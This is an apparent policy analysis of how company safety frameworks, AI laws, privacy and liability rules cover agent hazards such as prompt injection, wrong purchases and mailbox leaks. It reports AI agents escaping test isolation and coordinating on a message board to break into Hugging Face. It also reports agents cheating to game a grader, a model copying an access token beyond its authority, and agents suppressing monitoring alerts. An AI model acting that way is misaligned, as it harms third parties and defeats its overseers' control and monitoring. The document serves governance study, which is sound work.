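Several of ChatGPT agent's product mitigations also appear in the Preparedness Framework as possible safeguards against a misaligned model. An appendix lists sandboxes, systems that require a human to approve an agent's actions, and limits on internet access, credentials and stored information. OpenAI intends these for models that could cause severe harm by themselves, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary". A hijacked browser agent has been subverted by an adversary, but the harm it causes is normally far too small to count as severe.

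The appendix also suggests ways to test whether each control works. For human approval, a study could show that users with the relevant expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. For system limits, testers can check whether a model can escape a deliberately weaker version of the controls. OpenAI offers these as examples, not as a checklist.

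Ordinary permission prompts would probably not meet the standard for human approval. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Confirmation may work better for purchases, which are easier to understand. But the ChatGPT agent card measures whether the agent asks before financial transactions, not whether the user notices a wrong item or price, so an agent could score perfectly even if the user approved every transaction without reading it.

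### Where each developer reports agent hazards

OpenAI has changed how it classifies these hazards. In July 2025 it treated injection and mistakes as risks of one product. In September 2026 it presented them as findings about how its model Astra behaves in browsers and workplaces. It reported that Astra resisted injection better and took fewer "misaligned and potentially destructive actions", a group that includes unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. An unapproved purchase is now partly a matter for alignment research, the work of making models behave as intended. This change may bring larger tests and more attention from researchers, but it does not create a threshold or require a decision under the framework.

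Anthropic reports prompt injection results and tests of destructive actions in its system cards. It has described Claude Code's permission system and Claude's unintended actions on outside websites in separate publications. OpenAI notes that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The current version of Anthropic's policy recommends a strong argument that risk is low, but only where the harm could be catastrophic. Such an argument would be valuable to a customer if it covered prompt injection.

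Google's formal process ends similarly. Google DeepMind says its risk assessments identify risks systematically, analyse a model's capabilities and end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Its Frontier Safety Framework does not list attacks on a user's agent among its areas. Google has explained its defences against indirect injection in a post about Workspace, its office software, but gave no figure for Gemini 3's resistance. It has therefore published less information about this hazard that an outsider could check than either OpenAI or Anthropic has.

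### The reason for the split

In the footnote that sets the framework's high bar for severe harm, OpenAI justifies the bar on the grounds that the worst risks should get the most attention. Giving biological risk that attention for ChatGPT agent took outside specialists, a detailed threat model, several red-teaming campaigns and help from two governments. A company that repeated this work for every new shopping feature would have fewer experts available to work on pathogens.

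Speed is another practical argument, since users would be worse off if every update to the injection filters had to wait for committee review. The framework already avoids some of this delay because its Safeguards Reports can reuse protections from earlier deployments and the Safety Advisory Group has a fast track for urgent risks.

Both arguments support a lighter procedure for smaller harms, but neither is a reason not to publish a minimum score, name a decision-maker or describe the remaining risk. Doing all three would take little effort compared with the tests that OpenAI already runs. According to the footnote, other parts of the company's safety work cover the lesser harms, but it doesn't explain how the company decides in those areas that a risk is low enough.

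## When an unauthorised action becomes a framework matter

Some unauthorised actions by agents affect a company's framework even when they cause little damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while looking for answers to a test. The known losses were far below what OpenAI defines as severe harm, but OpenAI then announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Whether an unauthorised action counts as a framework risk depends on what made the agent dangerous as well as on how much harm the action caused.

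### Ability, tendency and permission

An agent's danger depends on what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has permission to do. All three contributed when GPT-5.6 Sol copied a saved access token to a remote machine to keep a job running. The model was able to find and use the token, and it tended to work around failures instead of reporting them. The user's set-up let it open the folder that held the token, although the user had never approved moving credentials between machines.

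Testers measure a model's ability by pushing it as hard as they can and recording its best result. They measure its tendencies by giving it ordinary work and counting how often it does something nobody wanted. Users and employers set its permissions, often after release, and can change them with one click, so permission isn't a property of the model.

Frameworks mostly set their thresholds by capability, which makes sense for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to build a pathogen supplies the harmful intention and will try to get around the model's refusals. But when a user intends no harm and only wants a train ticket, any harm depends mainly on how readily the agent exceeds its authority or follows instructions from strangers, and on what it can access.

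Tendency is hard to turn into a threshold because it varies with the task and the setting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

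### Long-range autonomy and loss of control

Two of OpenAI's categories could cover an agent that acts without authority. One is Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI studies this ability but has set no threshold for it, so a strong result doesn't by itself require new safeguards.

The other is loss of control, in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI defines it as the risk from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An ordinary shopping agent could in principle take money or evade a user's controls, so this definition is much closer to agent hazards than the biological or cyber categories are.

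The category's three tiers, however, are defined by ability:

| Tier | Skill at tasks | Ability to deceive or avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection by various methods, including monitoring of its reasoning |
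| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

A clumsy agent could stay in Tier 1 even if it often took money and never hid it, and a highly capable agent could be in Tier 3 without ever having taken any. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

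The framework's general requirement of severe harm applies here too. An agent that stole $50 would fit the wording on theft but cause far less harm than OpenAI's example of $1 billion in losses.

### A purchase, a transfer and a bypass

OpenAI has not published rulings on how this wording applies to everyday cases, so the following are inferences from the text.

A mistaken purchase falls outside it. Theft ordinarily requires dishonesty, and a human assistant who was asked to find cheap eggs but bought expensive ones would have wasted the employer's money, not stolen it. Operator did skip a confirmation when it bought the eggs, but it seems to have misunderstood the request rather than evaded a control. An agent that split a $180 order into two payments to get around a $100 limit would fit better.

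A hijacked transfer is harder to classify. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an agent send $1,000 to a stranger. A person who did this knowingly would be a thief, but if a human assistant paid a forged invoice in good faith, the crime would be the forger's. It is also unclear whether conduct is "autonomous" when an attacker dictates it. The part of the definition about being unable to direct a model fits better, since the user briefly cannot direct the agent. But the user can still close the session, and the developer can retrain the model or shut it down.

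Deliberately bypassing a restriction is the unauthorised action that comes closest to being a framework matter. Sol's use of the token arguably evaded the limits of what its user had authorised. The case in which Claude took a token from a state agency's dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee is less clear. A person who did the same might be accused of theft, but OpenAI's wording on evasion mentions only the controls of the model's developer and user, and the agency was neither.

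The list of crimes also leaves out unauthorised entry to a computer and destruction of property. An agent that knowingly wiped a company's files would have to qualify in some other way, for example by evading a control to reach them.

None of these actions would cause severe harm on its own, but bypasses can escalate because an agent that gets past one barrier may find passwords or tools that help it get past the next.

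### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents escalated in this way during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, where they obtained limited private data. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. An independent investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

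The agents were trying to do well on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the later intrusions did not raise their scores.

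Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it when another agent posted a message telling it to. This resembles prompt injection because text from a source with no authority changed what the agent did. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

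The setting had a large effect on the models' behaviour. OpenAI had left out many of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. In an evaluation built after the incident, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. A test of the model's maximum ability would not have predicted its behaviour in either setting.

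This result is reassuring about products, but it shows how much depends on safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's monitors were not running on these evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had noticed some of the earlier activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know what that activity meant.

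Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told them he blamed both inadequate controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it.

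### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote in its statement of 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. The company said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, a requirement that concerns how models tend to behave. On 28 September, OpenAI added that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

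Another incident exposed a gap in reporting. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. The European code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harms, but as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, the incident was not clearly either. OpenAI had treated it as misalignment, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident.

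The scheme OpenAI published on 16 September covers conduct of this kind. As Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to disclose a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership.

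Some of the six cases OpenAI disclosed that day closely resemble agent hazards. To get citations or image-search results, models twice uploaded material, including data and an image, to public file-hosting services without asking the user. In another case, agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. If the files had contained a customer's private records, the uploads would have leaked them without an attacker. OpenAI now has a process for disclosing such conduct, however small the loss, but it is voluntary and has no threshold at which the company must withdraw an agent.

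On 18 November OpenAI described its safeguards across a model's life, which *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models train without an internet connection during research, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the same article reports. Monitoring now covers most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

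By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have replaced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. But some of the new safeguards had reached customers' agents. For Astra, OpenAI designed protections against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT and Codex may ask the user to review a flagged action, whereas an API task stops. OpenAI warned that these protections could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

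Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models can receive alerts about suspected misalignment. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, a notice that a request was paused does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. If the agent had already sent a payment, the company that built it would have to find this out from its own records.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

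Anthropic addresses misalignment in the Risk Reports it publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, it argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. An agent that dodges a database fee doesn't cause catastrophic harm, but its conduct is evidence about how the same model might behave when more is at stake.

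METR published a review of that section on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

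METR's agreement therefore rests mostly on the models' limited ability, and it will count for less as models improve. It also does little to reassure someone who uses an agent for email, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be able to forward a mailbox to a stranger.

### A hijacked agent with strong cyber skills

One event can involve both a product hazard and a framework risk. Suppose a company gives a coding agent built on Astra a terminal and access to its internal network. A stranger hides instructions in a bug report, which the agent reads while sorting reports. A weak model that obeyed them might leak a file. But according to OpenAI, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human guidance, provided it has suitable tools and access. A hijacked Astra could spread the attack through the company's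 network and perhaps to its customers.

A network attack by a hijacked agent would be both a prompt injection, which OpenAI handles through product mitigations, and a cyberattack, which falls under one of its Tracked Categories. Safeguards that depend on the user's identity would help little. OpenAI restricts who can use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, but the hijacked agent might be working for a customer with approved access, and banning that customer's account would punish the victim. Monitors that examine the agent's actions are more likely to catch the attack, because attacking a network looks suspicious whoever ordered it.

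A rough calculation shows why developers need to assess the two risks together. The chance that one planted instruction leads to a successful attack is:

chance that the agent follows it × chance that the agent can complete the attack

Suppose an older model follows 4% of such instructions and can complete 1% of the attacks it begins, while a newer one follows only 2% but can complete half:

Older model: 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500

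Newer model: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one in 100

With these assumed figures, the newer model is twice as good at resisting injection but 25 times as likely to carry out the attack. A system card that reported only injection resistance would show an improvement.

Restricting permissions could reduce the danger whichever model the company used. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require companies that deploy AI and people who use it, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. In this example, the company could run the agent on a machine with no connection to its internal network. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face also started in an environment meant to isolate them, so a limit that would contain a weaker model may not contain one with Astra's skills.

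## What laws and standards cover

A developer's frontier safety framework is a company policy, so a user cannot enforce it when an agent forwards their mailbox to a stranger. A law could require the developer to assess the danger before release, report the leak afterwards or compensate the people harmed, but few laws do all three.

Suppose a company sells consumers an email agent built on its own frontier model. Over one weekend, an attacker's email makes the agent forward messages from 10,000 users' mailboxes to an outside address. 6,000 of the users live in California and 4,000 in France. The stolen messages include the names and medical information of 2,000 of the Californians. The company discovers the leak on Monday.

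### Frontier AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been binding since 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

Under the statute, a catastrophic risk is one in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

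- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control closely follows the last two items. As under that definition, a hijacked payment or a bypassed restriction might match the conduct described, but both are normally too small to qualify. The leak would qualify only if it cost each of the 10,000 users more than $100,000. A mistaken purchase meets neither the conduct requirement nor the size requirement.

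The duty to report under SB 53 is nearly as narrow. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control. They also include cases, even without harm, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent fooled by a stranger's email is not deceiving its developer, so the company would not have to report the leak.

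California's *SB 53* requires incident reports to go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It also lets the public report incidents, but exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but users get no right to compensation.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Anthropic has proposed a federal law with thresholds modeled on SB 53's, which would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according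 to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with it. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

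This second duty could cover a mass leak, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and one weakness in a popular model could expose people in every member state. But the AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and a tendency to follow strangers' instructions is not really a capability. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also applies the chapter only to providers of models, not to providers of AI systems such as a finished email agent. Accidental deletions and bad purchases are much harder to classify as systemic risks.

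The EU's incident rules are somewhat broader than California's. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the AI Act, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights is also a serious incident. The company in the example could therefore have to report the leak to the EU's AI Office, although a regulator might decide that only privacy law applies to a leak from an email product.

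### Data protection and the 10,000 mailboxes

Privacy law applies far more clearly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk, particularly when it uses new technology. Deploying an agent that reads whole mailboxes probably requires one. In California, privacy regulations in force since January 2026 require larger businesses to assess the risks before they start processing sensitive personal information, which under state law includes the contents of emails not addressed to the business.

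These binding duties require companies to assess an agent product in advance, with no minimum threshold for deaths or financial losses. But they concern the handling of personal data, so a company could comply fully without testing whether its agent buys the wrong item.

After the leak, several notification rules apply at once:

| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline | Does it apply to this leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
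| GDPR | Company tells the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Yes |
| GDPR | Company tells the people affected | Without undue delay | Yes, if the risk to them is high |
| California breach law | Company tells affected residents | 30 days after discovery | Yes, for the 2,000 whose medical information leaked |
| California breach law | Company tells the attorney general | 15 days after telling residents | Yes, because more than 500 residents receive notices |
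| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer tells the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | Probably, if the agent is installed software |
| US securities rules | Listed company tells investors | Four business days after judging the incident material | Only if it matters to investors |
| EU AI Act and code | Model provider tells the AI Office | Two days or more, depending on the harm | Arguable |
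| SB 53 | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |

The other 4,000 Californians might not be notified. State law requires notice only when certain kinds of information leak, such as a name together with a medical record or a bank account number and its access code, and love letters are not among them. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so it protects all 4,000 French users, as well as people who wrote to them and had never heard of the agent. If contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, the company may make a public announcement instead.

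The answers change if the user is an employee and the employer bought the agent. Under the GDPR, the employer would then normally be the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data), and the agent's supplier would be its processor. The supplier has to tell the employer of a breach without undue delay, and the employer has to notify the authority and the people affected. California law similarly requires a business that holds data for another to alert the data's owner. If one supplier served 200 employers, one attack could lead to 200 separate sets of notices.

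Every deadline depends on someone noticing the leak, which can take far longer than a weekend, as Anthropic's false police tip showed.

The GDPR also covers some errors without an attacker, because its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss and destruction. If an agent emails a payroll file to the wrong person or wipes a customer database, the controller may have to report it. California's breach law applies only if an unauthorised person acquired the data, so it doesn't cover simple deletion.

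### Compensation for a leak

Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of future misuse of personal data can count as damage. It also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were appropriate. The company would have to show that its filters, permissions and monitoring suited the risk. A low attack success rate would help, but it wouldn't explain why the agent could forward mail to an unknown address.

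Californians can claim fixed damages, currently $107 to $799 per person per incident, if certain kinds of unencrypted data were stolen because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. For the 2,000 people whose medical information leaked:

2,000 × $107 = $214,000

2,000 × $799 = $1,598,000

Users suing over a leak do not have to prove what a stolen medical record is worth, which removes a major obstacle. The dispute would centre on what counts as "reasonable". The company would argue that no developer can stop every prompt injection, and the users would reply that the company knew this and gave the agent full access anyway.

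### Cybersecurity duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, which include browsers and desktop applications. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so an agent's susceptibility to injected instructions seems to qualify. An agent that runs purely as an online service generally falls outside the Act, although its provider may have similar duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors.

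From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to design products according to a cybersecurity risk assessment and sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear how these requirements will apply to a weakness that OpenAI and Britain's NCSC do not expect anyone to eliminate. A regulator could accept limits on the damage, such as a cap on what an agent can send or spend, or it could treat each working attack as a separate vulnerability that the manufacturer must fix.

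### Consumer protection and product liability

Consumer protection law gives the best remedy for a wrong purchase, at least in Europe. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whether the user or the agent chose the item. The shop refunds the price, and the buyer usually pays for return postage. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms for specific dates, most passenger transport or food that spoils quickly, which leaves out some of the things people most want agents to buy. American buyers have no general equivalent and depend mainly on shops' return policies and payment law.

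The US Federal Trade Commission and the states can also sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer advertised that its agent always asks before paying, but knew from its tests that the agent often did not, that claim could be deceptive. A developer that promised less would be safer from such a suit, even if its agent made the same mistakes.

A new European directive on product liability applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defect does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. It could help someone whose agent erased family photographs, unless a free backup could restore them. It doesn't help the users in the mailbox leak, because privacy infringements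 alone do not trigger liability. Purely financial losses, such as an overpriced flight, are also excluded.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault when AI caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such legislation with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One difficulty is assigning responsibility when different companies supply the model, the agent and its tools.

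American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product under product liability law. Florida has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and two of the ten counts are for product liability and two are for negligence. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the product liability claims the most consequential. The case concerns a chatbot, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help people who sue over agents. Most states would still limit their negligence and product claims for purely financial losses. LawAI, a legal research institute, told Congress that existing liability law will handle some AI harms well but may leave other victims uncompensated.

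Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer of an agent that deleted data by mistake can still argue that the user gave it reckless permissions or that nobody could have foreseen the error.

### Guidance written for agents

Three public bodies and industry groups have published or begun work that deals directly with agents, and none of it is binding.

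In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had already asked the public how to secure agents against threats such as indirect prompt injection. NIST is also studying how an agent should identify itself to other software and prove what its user authorised. This work is relevant to unauthorised purchases as well as theft. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

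Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. For example, they should decide which actions need human approval, such as payments or irreversible deletions, and guard against people approving by habit. Of the three, this framework comes closest to a duty to assess an agent before release, but organisations are not legally required to follow it.

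OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first entry, agent goal hijack, covers prompt injection. Others cover misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, poisoned memory and the exploitation of users' trust in an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of a saved token would fall under abuse of identities and privileges. Because the list covers security risks, it has no entry for accidental errors, such as getting a shoe size wrong.

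Such guidance can still affect a lawsuit. If the company in the example had let its agent send mail anywhere, its users could cite these documents as evidence that the industry knew of the danger and had recommended controls. A judge would not have to accept them as defining reasonable security, but would find it hard to disregard them.

### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports the deadline for auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

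Until those standards appear, nobody can tell whether auditors will examine an agent's spending limits or only its safeguards against catastrophes. The accord gives users no compensation. But a company that publicly promises a control and then neglects it may face a claim of deception, which is part of California's case against OpenAI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on general law. It alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

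California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has published since the Hugging Face hack.

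The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be small:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted every person the company had misled, the total could be very large. California is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order that OpenAI change its practices. That order could matter more than the fines because it could require controls that SB 53 does not.

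No court had ruled on these claims by early December. If California wins, the state could use the same law against a company that misled customers about an email or shopping agent, without having to show 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But the case concerns agents that attacked another company during testing, and a victory would not establish that an ordinary prompt injection or a mistaken purchase is an unfair practice.

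### The SAFE AI Act and other bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is its only Republican backer. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, and lets states adopt stronger rules.

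Hashim and colleagues describe government evaluators who would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability, as they describe it, does not depend on a catastrophe, unlike the thresholds in SB 53, so it could cover a case like Claude's unpaid use of a state agency's database.

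Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but would leave the testing to independent organisations. Other proposals focus on lawsuits. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has sections on the liability of developers and deployers for harm to a business or consumer. Another section covers unconscionable limits to liability and could affect the terms of service that users accept without reading.

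None of these bills is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law on January 1, 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

The words "third parties" may also exclude the people who use agents most. A company whose server an agent damages is plainly a third party, and so are the friends and doctors whose messages the attacker stole in the mailbox leak. But the 10,000 users in that leak are the developer's customers, and a court might limit them to claims under their contract with the developer.

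## Whether the split leaves a governance gap

One testable definition is that a governance gap exists when a hazard is material and nobody outside the product team is required to set a limit on it, accept the residual risk, publish the result or answer for a failure. A hazard is material if users who knew its size would change what they let the agent do. The body outside the product team could be a safety committee in the same company, a regulator or a court. Voluntary steps don't count, because a company can drop them before its next launch.

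The AI and privacy laws of California and the EU do not limit how often an agent may obey a stranger or buy the wrong thing, and neither do the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also do not assign anyone to accept the remaining risk of these errors, or require developers to publish how often their agents make them. Privacy law comes closest, because it requires many companies to assess the risks to personal data before they start processing it.

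The four agent hazards differ mainly in who can be held responsible for a failure. A company whose agent leaks European users' mail faces action by a data protection authority and claims for damages. An American whose agent books the wrong hotel may have no one to claim compensation from. The governance gap is therefore widest for purchases, where losses are usually small. It is narrower for data theft, which can cause large losses.

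Most software would fail the same test. No law caps the number of faults in a spreadsheet program, and few people would call that a governance gap. Unlike a spreadsheet, though, an agent may follow instructions that a stranger has put in a hotel review, and it may spend its owner's money. Zhang and colleagues observe that none of the agent products in their timeline launched under a binding standard written for agents. They argue that the problem is more than delay, because existing rules mostly govern what AI systems write, not what they do. Still, the lack of a rule for agents matters only if general law and ordinary company practice fail to do the same job.

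### Launches without a minimum score

Without a threshold, a worse test result need not delay a product's launch. ChatGPT agent, for example, launched even though its model resisted data theft less well than the previous model. The team may have had good reasons, such as stronger filters elsewhere in the product, but no published rule required it to convince anyone else that the launch was justified.

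Defenders of the present arrangement answer that product teams also review launches and can fix a problem before a committee could meet. They have some evidence, since two companies have acted on such problems without needing a capability threshold. OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw it take unwanted actions, and Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the live internet after Claude misused real websites.

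However, both companies acted after something had gone wrong, and a minimum score need not slow repairs. A company could let its engineers ship better filters at any time and seek outside approval only when a new version does worse on a test or gains a new permission.

A framework threshold might not hold back a launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks without specifying how much assurance is enough. That standard would be compatible with any level of danger. If OpenAI applied the same wording to prompt injection, someone senior would have to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, but customers would still not know what score was too low.

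### Small losses across many users

Errors too small for any one person to pursue can add up. Suppose an agent makes five million purchases a month, one in 500 is wrong, and the buyer of a wrong item fails to recover $30 on average:

5,000,000 × 0.002 × $30 = $300,000 a month

Over a year that comes to $3.6 million, taken from 10,000 buyers a month who each have little reason to do more than complain.

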